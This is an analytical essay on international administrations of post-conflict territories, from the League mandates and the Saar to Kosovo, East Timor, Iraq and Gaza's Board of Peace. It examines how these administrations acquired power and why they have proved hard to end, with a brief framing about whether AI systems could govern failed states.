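# International administrations of post-conflict territories: how they take power, why they are hard to end, and what they suggest about AI systems governing failed states

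## What an international administration is

An international administration is the government of a territory by an outside body that holds some or all legislative, executive and judicial power there. The body can be the United Nations, a coalition of states, or an office set up by a group of states. Since the 1990s, such bodies have mostly taken over territories that had just come out of a war, and have promised to pass power to local institutions later. The official who heads the administration is called the administrator.

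Most of the literature is about four cases: the Office of the High Representative (OHR) in Bosnia and Herzegovina, the UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK), the UN Transitional Administration in East Timor (UNTAET), and the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), through which the United States and its allies ran Iraq. The American law professor Rosa Brooks (2005) gives the same four examples in *Failed States, or the State as Failure?*, though she describes the Bosnian one as supervision. Oddly, all four used foreign authority to try to establish self-government. In *You, the People*, a report for the International Peace Academy, Chesterman (2003) asked whether temporary, benevolent foreign autocracy can produce lasting self-government that people accept.

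That question also interests people asking whether governments might one day put AI systems in charge of such territories. These administrations are the closest record of outsiders taking near-total power over a failed state while promising to return it. Anyone who made the same promise for an AI administrator would have to explain who could end its authority and whether local people could still run the territory afterwards.

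### Peacekeeping, aid, colonial rule and occupation

The simplest way to distinguish an international administration from a peacekeeping, aid or advisory mission is by who prevails when a foreign official and a local minister disagree about a law. If the foreign official's decision stands, outsiders govern the territory, whatever they call themselves.

Traditional peacekeeping puts troops between parties who have agreed to have them there. The troops stay impartial, use as little force as they can and govern nobody. Chesterman separates two later generations of missions. The second, in places such as Cambodia and Mozambique, took on a wider range of tasks. The third began in Somalia, where the UN authorised troops to enforce peace. Peacekeeping and government sometimes overlap. In Namibia and Cambodia, the UN held some civilian authority as well as supervising elections. The two were also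 harder to tell apart because, when Chesterman wrote, the UN's peacekeeping department managed the international administrations too. He attributed that arrangement to historical accident and to governments' reluctance to accept the temporary rule of territory as a proper task for the UN.

Donors and advisers can press a government hard, and a poor government may have little real choice, but local officials still sign the laws. International administrators often borrow the donors' term "local ownership". Chesterman thinks they should stop, because an administration would be unnecessary if genuine local control were possible, and insincere talk of ownership breeds suspicion. He argues that local control should be the result of an administration and cannot also be the means of achieving it.

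An international administration claims to govern temporarily and for the benefit of the inhabitants, whereas colonial powers ruled largely for their own benefit and seldom set a date for leaving. Chesterman grants that decolonisation may be a better model for these missions than the occupations of Germany and Japan after 1945, but he also understands why people object to such language only half a century after a third of the world's population lived under colonial rule. The two forms of rule are still similar for the inhabitants, who could not vote out their governors under either.

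Military occupation is the closest thing to international administration, and the difference is mostly legal. The law of occupation, which rests on the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, applies when an army controls foreign territory. The occupier may protect its own forces, but it must restore public order, ensure food, medicine and public health, and respect existing laws unless absolutely prevented. As a caretaker, it has little power to change laws or institutions. An administration whose whole purpose is to remake them therefore needs further authority, which has usually come from the UN Security Council.

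The CPA was an occupation in this strict sense. The Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers in Iraq, then gave them tasks that went beyond a caretaker's. The OHR is at the other edge of the category. Bosnia has had its own elected parliaments, ministers and courts throughout, and the High Representative began as an overseer of the civilian side of the peace agreement. Since December 1997, the High Representative has also claimed the Bonn powers, which Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) describes as the authority to impose legislation and remove public officials. Because the High Representative can override Bosnian officials, Bosnia passes the test of the disagreeing minister and belongs with the others.

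Chesterman would give these legal distinctions less weight. He writes that UNMIK and the High Representative both govern through military occupation, because foreign troops back them and their power is imposed however good their intentions. That seems right about where their power comes from, but the legal form still matters because it determines what an administrator may change and who can order the administrator to leave.

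### The institutions behind an administration

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. Because the veto applies to closing a mission as well as opening one, a single permanent member can keep a mission going if it has no expiry date.

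Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to answer a threat to peace with measures that bind all member states, including military force. The Council can use it to send a mission into a territory without the consent of the government that owns it, though Yugoslavia and Indonesia both agreed, under heavy pressure, before the UN took over Kosovo and East Timor. The Council invoked Chapter VII for both missions and for Iraq.

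The UN Secretary-General appoints a Special Representative to run a mission. In Kosovo and East Timor, the Special Representative administered the territory, with authority closer to a head of government's than to an ambassador's. Bosnia instead has a High Representative, a post created by the 1995 peace agreement. The Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organisations, chooses the holder.

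### The four main cases

War among Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats killed about 100,000 people in Bosnia and Herzegovina from 1992 to 1995. The Dayton Peace Agreement ended the war and left a country of between 3.5 and 4 million people with a weak central government over two autonomous entities, the Serb-majority Republika Srpska and the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation. The High Representative has overseen the civilian side of the settlement since December 1995. Louis Crishock, an American diplomat, was acting High Representative on 2 December 2026 (Sarajevo Times, *Crishock after the PIC Session*, 2026).

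**Kosovo.** Serbian forces fought an ethnic Albanian insurgency in 1998 and 1999 and drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians out of the province. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks until those forces withdrew. In June 1999 the Security Council put Kosovo and its population of just under two million under a UN mission, UNMIK, but left it legally part of Yugoslavia. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008. Kosovo's own institutions now govern it, but UNMIK remains, and its head, Peter Due, still briefs the Council, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

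**East Timor.** Indonesia invaded this former Portuguese colony in 1975 and held it for 24 years. When the inhabitants voted for independence in August 1999, militias backed by the Indonesian army killed more than a thousand people and burned most of the towns. An Australian-led force restored order, and from October 1999 UNTAET governed some 800,000 people under the Brazilian diplomat Sérgio Vieira de Mello. UNTAET held what Chesterman calls effectively sovereign powers until independence on 20 May 2002.

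**Iraq.** An American-led coalition invaded in March 2003 and overthrew Saddam Hussein's government within weeks. The CPA, under the American diplomat Paul Bremer, then governed about 25 million people, roughly four times the combined population of the other three territories. It dissolved itself on 28 June 2004 and passed formal authority to an Iraqi interim government, but the foreign troops stayed.

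| Case | Start | Formal end | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina (OHR) | December 1995; power to impose laws from December 1997 | None | Open, under an acting High Representative |
| Kosovo (UNMIK) | June 1999 | None | Open, though Kosovo's own institutions govern |
| East Timor (UNTAET) | October 1999 | 20 May 2002 | Closed; the territory is an independent state, Timor-Leste |
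| Iraq (CPA) | May 2003 | 28 June 2004 | Closed; Iraq has an elected government |

### The exit problem

The four administrations in the table show two ways an exit can go wrong. Two have not ended, while the other two ended quickly and serious violence followed in both places.

Bosnia shows how an office can last without anyone quite deciding that it should. Christian Schmidt announced his resignation as High Representative in May 2026. The Steering Board met in June but could not agree on a successor, Xinhua reported. Crishock took over as acting head on 1 July, and the members then missed their own 14 July deadline for a permanent appointment. The office's mandate continued despite the disagreement over who should lead it. In December the members still had no candidate, and the "5+2" conditions for closing the office were still unmet, according to the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna's *Počelo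 dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026).

UNMIK has followed the same course more quietly. The Security Council discussed Kosovo four times a year until 2018 and has done so twice a year since 2020, according to Federalna's *Počela sjednica Savjeta bezbjednosti Ujedinjenih nacija o novom Guterresovom izvještaju o radu* (2026), but the mission has stayed. In April 2026 the Council was considering a strategic review of the mission, UN News reported in *Kosovo mission head warns ‘mistrust’ threatens post-election stability* (2026). Six months later the United States called for the mission to close, and Russia and China objected, according to Sufaj's *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën* (2026).

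A long stay causes problems of its own, even when the administrator means well. Local politicians who cannot take the final decision have less reason to compromise, and can blame the foreign administrator for whatever goes wrong. Chesterman saw early signs of this in Kosovo by 2003. Nobody had said whether the territory would become a state, and he judged that this ambiguity held back the growth of a mature political class and frightened off investors. Many Kosovars blamed the UN for the ambiguity, although it came from a bargain between the United States and Russia. East Timor also had delays and inefficiencies, but there the UN could point to independence as an agreed goal with a timetable.

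The opposite failure is to leave before local institutions can function on their own. Chesterman argues that outsiders do this mainly because funding depends on how prominent a foreign crisis is in the domestic politics of donor states, and that prominence fades. Governments are even more reluctant to commit troops than money. In East Timor, the new army and police fought each other in 2006, four years after UNTAET closed, and the government had to ask foreign troops to return. Iraq was in a sectarian civil war within two years of the CPA's departure.

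Neither case is clear evidence that a longer stay would have helped. Rivalries among Timorese leaders drove much of the 2006 crisis. In Iraq, the occupation itself fuelled the insurgency, so more months of foreign rule might have made it worse. Trying to avoid leaving too early also raises the risk of staying too long. While outsiders do the work of government, local officials get less practice at it, so leaving looks premature for as long as the outsiders stay.

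### The term "failed state"

People who propose that outsiders govern a state usually start by claiming that the state has failed. Brooks observes that most definitions contrast failed states with successful ones, which control their territory and population, deal with other states, hold a monopoly of legitimate violence and supply their people with adequate social goods. A failed state has lost control over the means of violence and can provide neither peace nor services. The political scientist Robert Rotberg, whom she cites, classed only a handful of the world's 191 states as failed in 2002 and several dozen more as "weak".

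Some states do lack a functioning central government, as Somalia did in the 1990s. Brooks notes that, in law, a society without a government cannot enter into treaties, enforce contracts or protect property. But she objects to the word "failed" because it suggests an earlier success that outsiders can restore. She argues that most of the states called failed never met the definition of a successful state, so "rebuilding" them means building something new. She cites a 2003 count by Minxin Pei and Sara Kasper of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, which found four successes in sixteen American attempts at nation-building. The count fits her argument without proving it, since too little money or too few troops could produce the same result.

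Other critics object that the label prejudges who is to blame. The international lawyer Ralph Wilde argued in 2003 that it places responsibility on the society that broke down and obscures the role of foreign powers. Iraq is the clearest example. Brooks herself includes it among the efforts to repair failed states, and adds that outsiders had caused its government to collapse.

The label "failed state" doesn't fit the other main cases much better. Kosovo was a province and East Timor was an occupied territory, so neither had a state of its own that could fail. Bosnia comes closest, although it had been independent for only a few weeks when full-scale war began.

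The term "failed state" became common after Gerald Helman and Steven Ratner published *Saving Failed States* in *Foreign Policy* in the winter of 1992–93. They described a state "utterly incapable of sustaining itself as a member of the international community" and suggested that the UN act as conservator for such states, much as a court appoints someone to manage the affairs of a person who cannot. The term therefore reached a wide public together with a case for outside government.

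## How earlier outside administrations ended

Outside government was already an old practice when Helman and Ratner proposed it for failed states. After the First World War, the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, governed or supervised more than a dozen territories. The UN and the victors of the Second World War later set up other administrations. All of these have ended, so they are better evidence than Bosnia or Kosovo of what causes an administration to end.

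### The Saar and Danzig

The Treaty of Versailles separated both territories from Germany. A five-member commission appointed by the League's Council governed the Saar, a coal-mining district on the French border with about 800,000 people by the 1930s. France received the mines. The treaty provided that after fifteen years the inhabitants would choose between Germany, France and continued League rule.

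The inhabitants of the Saar voted on 13 January 1935, with a turnout of 98%. Germany won 90.7% of the valid votes, the League 8.9% and France 0.4%. The League handed the territory over on 1 March. Few administrations have ended so punctually or with so clear a mandate from the inhabitants. But the drafters of 1919 had set the timing of the vote without knowing what kind of government Germany would have by then. By 1935 Hitler was in power, and many opponents of the Nazis who had campaigned for League rule had to flee.

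Danzig, a mostly German port of about 400,000 people, became a "free city" in 1920 to give Poland access to the sea. It had its own elected parliament, while Poland conducted its foreign relations. A League of Nations High Commissioner settled disputes between the two, which made him more of an arbitrator than a governor. Nobody had agreed how or when the arrangement would end. The Nazis won control of the parliament in 1933, and the League's members did little to defend the constitution they had guaranteed. Germany annexed the city on 1 September 1939, the day it invaded Poland.

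### The League mandates and the conditions of 1931

The mandates covered former German colonies and Ottoman provinces. One state, called the mandatory, governed each territory and reported every year to the Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel of experts that advised the League's Council. The League sorted the territories into three classes:

- **Class A** was made up of Iraq, Syria and Lebanon, and Palestine with Transjordan. The League provisionally recognised these as independent nations that needed help until they could "stand alone".
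- **Class B** covered most of Germany's former colonies in tropical Africa, where the mandatory governed directly.
- **Class C** consisted of South West Africa and a number of Pacific islands, which the mandatory could run as part of its own territory.

No class of League of Nations mandate had a timetable for ending. How to end a mandate became a pressing question only because Britain wanted to end one. *The Termination of the A Mandates* (Bentwich, 1933) describes how Britain offered in 1927 to support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932 if the country made good progress. Iraqi nationalists were not satisfied, and in 1929 Britain dropped the condition. The League's Council then asked the Permanent Mandates Commission what any territory should have to show before its mandate ended. The Commission's vice-president, Van Rees, thought that a mandate was a contract between the Council and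 the mandatory, the country governing the territory, so the Council could end one only if the mandatory asked.

In 1931 the Permanent Mandates Commission (1931) drew up five conditions and applied them to Iraq:

| Condition | Finding on Iraq |
|---|---|
| A settled government and an administration able to run essential services | Met, since the Commission had no information to the contrary |
| The ability to maintain its territory and independence | Beyond Iraq's own forces, but met if Iraq joined the League and its alliance with Britain took effect |
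| The ability to keep the peace throughout the territory | Met, on Britain's assurance |
| Enough money for normal government needs | Sound for the present, with no opinion on a currency not yet in circulation |
| Laws and courts giving equal justice to all | Met, subject to some improvements and to judicial guarantees for foreigners |

The second finding is odd, because Iraq passed a test of independence by relying on its former governor for defence. The evidence was also weak, since the Commission admitted that it had never observed Iraq at first hand and had to rely on British reports, a British representative's explanations and petitions. Bentwich called its report "a study in caution and the gentle art of passing responsibility". The Commission said that it could not have considered ending the mandate if Britain had not accepted moral responsibility for Iraq's future conduct.

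Still, some of the British evidence clearly showed that Iraqis were doing most of the work of government by the early 1930s. Bentwich reports that the number of British and Indian officials in the Iraqi administration fell from 2,883 in 1920 to 182 in 1931. In 1930 the British High Commissioner commented on only 9% of the 450 resolutions that Iraqi ministers sent him.

Those figures could not show how that government would treat minorities. The Commission asked for a declaration of minority rights guaranteed by the League, but Britain opposed stationing a League representative in Iraq to monitor it. The Assyrians, a Christian community of about 40,000, many of them refugees from Turkey, were so alarmed that their leaders asked the League to help them emigrate or settle in Syria. In August 1933, ten months after Iraq joined the League, Iraqi troops and tribesmen killed hundreds of Assyrians,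 and by some estimates thousands.

Britain gave up the mandate but kept much of what it wanted from Iraq. *The Anglo-Iraqi Treaty of 1930* took effect when Iraq joined the League of Nations in October 1932 and was to last twenty-five years. Britain could choose sites for air bases near Basra and west of the Euphrates, and could keep forces at Hinaidi and Mosul for up to five years. British forces kept their existing jurisdictional and tax immunities. If Iraq wanted foreign military instructors, it had to choose British ones, and its main weapons had to be of the same type as Britain's. Either side could ask for a new treaty after twenty years, but that treaty would also have to protect British communications.

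The Permanent Mandates Commission thought some of these terms "somewhat unusual" but concluded that they did not explicitly infringe Iraq's independence. Bentwich compared the military terms to the relationship between a medieval client state and its suzerain, and later events supported the comparison. After a coup in 1941 brought in a government friendly to Germany, British forces invaded, removed it and stayed until 1947.

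Iraq was the only mandate to end before the Second World War. This put pressure on France, whose representative told the Commission that it would be morally difficult to refuse Syria what Iraq had received. France signed similar treaties with Syria and Lebanon in 1936 but never ratified them, and the last French troops left in 1946. Bentwich expected British control of Palestine to continue until Jews and Arabs learned to cooperate, however long that took. Britain instead left in May 1948, during a civil war and with no agreed successor.

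### South West Africa

In South West Africa, the mandatory power did not want to leave. South Africa had taken the territory from Germany in 1915 and held it as a class C mandate from 1920. When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa asked the UN to let it annex the territory. The UN refused, and South Africa then refused to place the territory under the UN's new trusteeship system. It governed as before and extended its apartheid laws there.

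The UN General Assembly declared South Africa's mandate over in October 1966. The Security Council called on South Africa to withdraw in March 1969, declared its presence illegal in January 1970 and, six months later, asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences followed. South Africa argued, much as Van Rees had, that nobody could end a mandate without the mandatory's consent. The Court rejected this in June 1971, holding that a serious breach justified ending the mandate and that the consent of the party in breach was not required. By thirteen votes to two, the judges ruled that South Africa must withdraw immediately. They also told other states not to recognise its rule, but made an exception for acts such as registering births and marriages, so that the inhabitants would not suffer.

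South Africa stayed for almost nineteen more years. The Security Council demanded UN-supervised elections in 1976 and approved a plan for them in 1978, but South Africa delayed while it fought the independence movement SWAPO and intervened in neighbouring Angola. South Africa agreed to leave in December 1988, in a settlement that also required Cuban troops to leave Angola. By then the war was costly, sanctions were hurting the South African economy and the Cold War was winding down. The UN supervised elections in November 1989, and the territory became independent as Namibia on 21 March 1990.

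The Court's opinion denied South Africa any legal title and made it harder for other governments to accept a settlement on South African terms. But South Africa kept control for more than 23 years after the mandate legally ended. A right to dismiss an administrator has little effect if the administrator commands the only army in the territory and nobody will use force to remove it.

### Trusteeship after 1945

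The UN Charter replaced the mandates with trusteeship, which some writers now want to revive for failed states. It made self-government or independence a stated goal for all eleven trust territories. The Trusteeship Council could send missions to inspect conditions, which the Mandates Commission could not do in Iraq.

The General Assembly went further in one case, giving Italy ten years to prepare its former colony of Somalia for independence. The territory became independent slightly early, on 1 July 1960. The fixed date guaranteed only that Italy would leave. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, though three decades of Somali politics, including a long military dictatorship and a lost war with Ethiopia, had more to do with that than the timetable did.

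The last trust territory, the Pacific island group of Palau, became independent on 1 October 1994. The United States, its former administrator, kept responsibility for its defence by agreement, much as Britain had kept its bases in Iraq.

### Germany and Japan

The Allies returned power to Germany and Japan in stages. After Germany's surrender in 1945, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union divided the country into zones and took supreme authority over it. The three western powers allowed a West German government to form in 1949, but kept control of disarmament, foreign affairs, reparations, foreign trade and the security of their own troops. They could also take back full authority if they thought security or democracy required it.

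The Western Allies ended their occupation of West Germany in May 1955 but kept their rights over Berlin, German reunification and a final peace settlement. They could also act to protect their forces until West Germany passed its own emergency laws in 1968. The remaining rights ended with the treaty on German unity, which was signed in 1990 and took effect in March 1991. Few people would say that outsiders still governed West Germany in the 1980s, because the reserved powers had become narrow enough for an elected government to run almost everything else.

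The American general Douglas MacArthur ruled Japan mainly by giving instructions to the Japanese government, whose ministries carried them out. The occupation ended on 28 April 1952, when the peace treaty took effect. A security treaty allowed American troops to stay, and the United States went on governing Okinawa until 1972.

Unlike a collapsed state, both countries had institutions and experienced officials to build on. Japan's ministries had survived the war. Germany's central government had not, but its town halls, courts and tax offices soon worked again, and many of the officials whom the Allies had dismissed as Nazis were back in public service by the early 1950s. The occupiers rewrote constitutions and chose who could hold office, but they did not have to teach a population how to run a modern state. Fear of the Soviet Union also gave the western Allies and local leaders a shared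 reason to restore self-government. The two occupations show that outsiders can reform a capable state and then leave, but they are poor evidence that outsiders can create one. This supports Chesterman's view that decolonisation is the closer comparison.

### Eastern Slavonia

Serb forces had held Eastern Slavonia, a region of Croatia, since 1991. By late 1995 Croatia had retaken its other Serb-held areas by force and could have attacked this one next. That November, the local Serb leaders agreed to return the region to Croatian control after a one-year transition, which either side could extend by up to a year. A UN mission called UNTAES, led by the American diplomat Jacques Klein and with about 5,000 troops, governed the region during the transition. The mission began in January 1996, disarmed the Serb forces, formed a mixed police force and organised local elections. It closed on 15 January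 1998, at the end of the second year.

The UN left gradually, keeping police monitors in place for another nine months before handing their work to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. UNTAES prevented another military offensive and transferred the territory on time, but it did not persuade many of the people it was protecting that they would be safe afterwards. European monitors estimated that more than 40% of the region's Serbs left during the two years of UN rule.

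### One institution or several?

Ralph Wilde, the critic of the term "failed state", argues in *From Danzig to East Timor and Beyond* (2001) that cases like these are examples of a single institution, territorial administration, which international organisations have used since the League of Nations. These organisations have turned to it to deal with disputes over who should control a territory and with local government that they considered bad or absent. In later work he traced the idea of trusteeship behind it back to colonial rule.

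Other lawyers make more distinctions among these administrations. Momirov (2011), in *Accountability of International Territorial Administrations*, treats the mandates and trust territories as precedents for the modern missions but classes the Saar and Danzig separately, as *sui generis* (one of a kind). Stahn (2005), in *Justice Under Transitional Administration*, describes the systematic rebuilding of justice systems by outsiders as relatively recent and traces it to the UN's failure in Somalia in the early 1990s. The mandates weaken that claim somewhat. Britain had placed its own judges in Iraq's courts, and Bentwich reports that a 1931 agreement raised their number just as the mandate was ending. The ambition to rebuild a whole system within a few years was new in the 1990s.

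The modern missions do not differ as a group from the older ones in how they end. Eastern Slavonia in 1998 looks much more like the Saar in 1935 than like Kosovo, although UNMIK began only a year and a half after UNTAES closed. This supports Wilde's view that the modern missions were not a new kind of institution. His account is less helpful on the difference between rule by an international body and rule by a single state. South Africa wanted to annex South West Africa and Britain wanted bases in Iraq, while the League commission in the Saar had no comparable interest in staying.

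### What the clean exits had in common

In both the Saar and Eastern Slavonia, the original agreement provided for the administration's end. Nobody had to prove that the inhabitants were ready for self-government, as Iraq had to in 1931 and Kosovo had to under modern exit criteria. The Saar's voters chose from a short list of outcomes, while only one was possible in Eastern Slavonia. Germany and Croatia both wanted their territory back, so delay would have brought protests from a government able to cause trouble.

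A date alone would probably not have been enough. Germany and Croatia already had the ministries, courts and police to govern the territories they received, so the outside administrations did not have to build a state before leaving. The two cleanest exits are therefore the cases least like a failed state. In 1999 East Timor had an agreed path to independence but no state ready to take over, and Kosovo also lacked an agreed final status.

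## How administrators get their powers, and who can end them

Most of the documents that established the modern administrations did not settle how outside rule would end, unlike the agreements for the Saar and Eastern Slavonia. Several were also vague about how much power they granted, so the administrators defined their own powers, usually in the first regulation they signed.

### Kosovo: Resolution 1244

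Yugoslavia accepted the terms for a UN mission on 3 June 1999, after ten weeks of NATO bombing. A week later those terms became part of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1244 (1999)*, which passed by fourteen votes to none, with China abstaining. Under international law, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by unlawful force, and lawyers still disagree about whether NATO's campaign was lawful. The dispute had little effect on the mission because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which made Yugoslavia's consent legally unnecessary. The consent mattered more in practice, because it let foreign troops enter without a land war.

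Nobody asked the inhabitants of Kosovo whether they agreed to the administration. Kosovo Albanian leaders had signed an earlier Western proposal, the Rambouillet accords, in March. But the Council addressed the Kosovo Liberation Army, the main Albanian armed group, only to demand that it stop its attacks and demilitarise.

The Council authorised an "interim administration" and listed its tasks. UNMIK was to perform basic civilian administrative functions "where and as long as required", keep law and order, organise elections, protect human rights and help refugees return. It was also to pass its responsibilities to local institutions as these developed, and to facilitate talks on Kosovo's future status. The resolution does not use the words "legislative" or "executive".

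On 25 July 1999 Bernard Kouchner, the French politician who headed UNMIK, signed the mission's first regulation, Regulation 1999/1, which gave the mission all legislative and executive authority in Kosovo, including the administration of the courts. He alone could exercise that authority, and he could appoint or dismiss any official, including judges. The regulation applied retroactively from the day of the Council's vote. Secretary-General Kofi Annan had interpreted the mandate the same way in a report two weeks earlier, and the Council did not overrule him.

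The broad reading was defensible, because Yugoslav officials had mostly gone and a mission can hardly keep law and order without deciding which laws apply. Still, "basic civilian administrative functions" is an odd phrase for near-absolute power, and no parliament or court in Kosovo was in a position to contest that reading.

### East Timor: Resolution 1272

In East Timor, the inhabitants had at least voted. In May 1999, Indonesia agreed with Portugal, which the UN still regarded as the territory's lawful administrator, that the UN would take over if voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia. In August, 78.5% of voters rejected it. Indonesia's highest assembly gave up its claim to the territory in October, a few days before the UN Security Council created UNTAET. The voters had chosen independence, but they had no say in how the UN would govern them until they became independent.

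This time, in Resolution 1272, the UN Security Council explicitly gave UNTAET "all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of justice", almost the words Kouchner had used three months earlier. The vote was unanimous, and the mandate initially ran until 31 January 2001, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 1272 (1999), Council Authorizes Strength of 1,600 Police* (1999). The Council later renewed the mandate twice, the second time only until independence day.

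UNTAET's first regulation, in November 1999, therefore added little. It gave the authority to Vieira de Mello and repeated the Council's instruction to consult the East Timorese. Kondoch, in *The United Nations Administration of East Timor*, describes the responsibilities of UNTAET and UNMIK as unprecedented in UN peacekeeping, although the UN had governed West New Guinea for seven months in 1962 and 1963.

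### Bosnia: Annex 10 of the Dayton agreement

The Bosnian arrangement had the firmest consent but granted the least power. Bosnia, Croatia, Yugoslavia and Bosnia's two entities all signed Annex 10 in December 1995, although the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, had negotiated for the Bosnian Serbs. The signatories asked for a High Representative to "facilitate" their own efforts to carry out the civilian side of the peace by monitoring progress, coordinating the many foreign agencies in the country and helping to resolve difficulties.

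Nothing in the annex lets the High Representative make laws or dismiss officials. But Article V makes the High Representative "the final authority in theater" on interpreting the agreement on civilian implementation, and it names no body that could overrule that interpretation. Bosnia's leaders had therefore agreed to a mediator who could decide the limits of the job. The High Representative issued no equivalent of Kouchner's regulation in the first months. Two years later, the Peace Implementation Council endorsed a reading of Article V that included the power to make laws and dismiss officials, known as the Bonn powers.

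### Iraq: occupation law and Resolutions 1483 and 1546

No Iraqi authority consented to the CPA, because the invasion had removed the government. An occupier's authority comes from its control of the territory. The law of occupation limits that authority but does not require anyone to grant it.

CPA Regulation 1, dated 16 May 2003, claimed "all executive, legislative and judicial authority necessary to achieve its objectives" and gave it to Bremer. The regulation cites Security Council Resolution 1483 as part of its legal basis, although the Council adopted that resolution six days after the regulation's date.

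In Resolution 1483, the Council called on the United States and Britain to promote Iraqis' welfare through "the effective administration of the territory" and to create conditions in which Iraqis could choose their own political future. It let the occupiers direct spending from a fund that received Iraq's oil revenue. But it also told them to obey the law of occupation, which limits changes to local laws. Lawyers have argued ever since about how far the instruction to administer Iraq relaxed those limits. The British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had warned Tony Blair in March 2003 that major structural economic reforms would be unlawful without the Council's authority. The CPA made such reforms anyway, and many of its laws stayed in force after it was dissolved.

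Resolution 1483 set no end date and provided only for a review within twelve months. The United States chose the date. In November 2003 the CPA agreed with the Iraqi Governing Council, which the CPA had appointed, to hand over power by the end of June 2004. The Security Council endorsed the plan in Resolution 1546 on 8 June 2004.

Unlike the other mandates, Resolution 1546 also included a promise by the Council to end the foreign troops' mandate early if Iraq's government asked. The government could therefore dismiss the troops, but it was unlikely to do so soon. The first government to hold this right was an interim one that a UN envoy, the CPA and the Governing Council had put together, and it depended on the troops for its survival.

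### The default rule

A default rule determines what happens to a mandate if nobody takes a new decision. The four administrations had these rules:

| Administration | If nobody takes a new decision | What it takes to change that |
|---|---|---|
| UNMIK | It continues | A Council resolution to end or alter it |
| UNTAET | It lapses on the date in the current mandate | A Council resolution to renew it |
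| OHR | It continues, since Annex 10 has no end date | In practice, agreement on the Steering Board |
| CPA | It continues | A decision by the occupying powers to leave |

In Kosovo the Council set an initial period of twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". A single veto can therefore keep UNMIK open. In East Timor the Council had to pass a resolution to keep the mission going, so one permanent member could have closed it by vetoing the renewal.

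A hypothetical example shows how much the rule for ending a mission matters. Ignoring the nine-vote requirement, suppose that each of the five permanent members has an 80% chance of wanting a mission to end, independently of the others, and vetoes any resolution it disagrees with. Under Kosovo's rule, the mission ends only if all five want it to end. The probability of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the mission continues 67% of the time. Under East Timor's rule, with the members' views unchanged, the mission continues only if all five want to keep it, and the probability of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If each member were equally likely to want either outcome, the mission would continue 97% of the time under Kosovo's rule and 3% under East Timor's.

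The example exaggerates the danger to a mission that needs renewal, because permanent members often abstain when they only mildly dislike a proposal. It also understates how long a mission like UNMIK can last. If the members formed new and independent views every year, a mission under the rule used for Kosovo would last about three years on average, but UNMIK has lasted more than 27. Russia supports Serbia, which relies on Resolution 1244 in its claim to Kosovo, and that interest does not change from year to year. Russia was still opposing closure in 2026.

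When a mission's mandate expires unless the Security Council renews it, one permanent member can end the mission with a veto. In February 1999 China vetoed the renewal of a UN force in Macedonia shortly after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan, and the force had to leave. That veto came less than four months before the Kosovo mandate was adopted, and it probably helps explain why Western governments wanted a mandate that did not need renewing. In 2009 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's observer mission in Georgia, which ended that mission.

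A renewal date also gives each permanent member bargaining power. In June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN police mission in Bosnia because it wanted peacekeepers protected from the new International Criminal Court. It had no objection to the mission itself. The Council extended the mission for short periods until it agreed to a one-year exemption in July. An administration that expires unless renewed is easier to end, but a permanent member can also end it for reasons unrelated to the territory.

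### Gaza's Board of Peace

The UN Security Council set its newest mandate to expire. A ceasefire between Israel and Hamas took effect in Gaza on 10 October 2025, two years into the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The ceasefire was part of President Trump's twenty-point plan, which the Council endorsed that November in *Resolution 2803 (2025)*. The resolution authorised two bodies that Southey (2025), in *The Security Council as Architect?*, calls novel: a Board of Peace as a transitional administration, and an International Stabilization Force to provide security and oversee disarmament.

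The Council created UNTAET, but it only "welcomes" the establishment of the Board. Its resolution on the Board omits the usual statement that the Council is acting under Chapter VII. Under the plan, Trump chairs the Board, and the resolution contains no procedure for replacing him. By contrast, the Secretary-General appoints the head of UNMIK.

The Board's powers are broad and loosely defined. It sets the framework for rebuilding Gaza and coordinates the money. It may create agencies with their own legal personality to run a transitional government, deliver public services, manage the movement of people in and out, and carry out "any such additional tasks as may be necessary". A committee of Palestinian technocrats is to run the civil service from day to day under the Board's supervision. The force may use "all necessary measures" and takes strategic guidance from the Board. The resolution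 does not mention a power to make laws. Resolution 1244 did not either, and the clause on additional tasks leaves room for the Board to claim that power by regulation, as Kouchner did in Kosovo.

The Council recorded that "the parties have accepted" Trump's plan. Hamas had accepted parts of it but rejected the resolution as an international guardianship. The Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank and lost Gaza to Hamas in 2007, welcomed the resolution, but Gaza's inhabitants had no vote.

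The Board's authorisation expires on 31 December 2027 unless the Council acts, so any permanent member could veto a renewal, including Russia and China, which abstained in 2025. The United States could veto an attempt to end the authorisation earlier. The Board would still exist after the authorisation expired.

The resolution also sets a separate test for ending the Board's role, which is that the Palestinian Authority must have "satisfactorily completed its reform program" and be able to "securely and effectively take back control of Gaza". The Council did not say who would judge whether the Authority had met it. It referred instead to "various proposals", among them Trump's 2020 peace plan, which the Authority had rejected, and a later Saudi-French one. Israel's withdrawal depends on milestones that its army, the force, the plan's guarantors and the United States still had to agree on,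 and Israel may keep a security perimeter after that. If the Board's authorisation expires before the reforms are complete, nobody will be approved to take over.

### The case for Resolution 2803 and the case against

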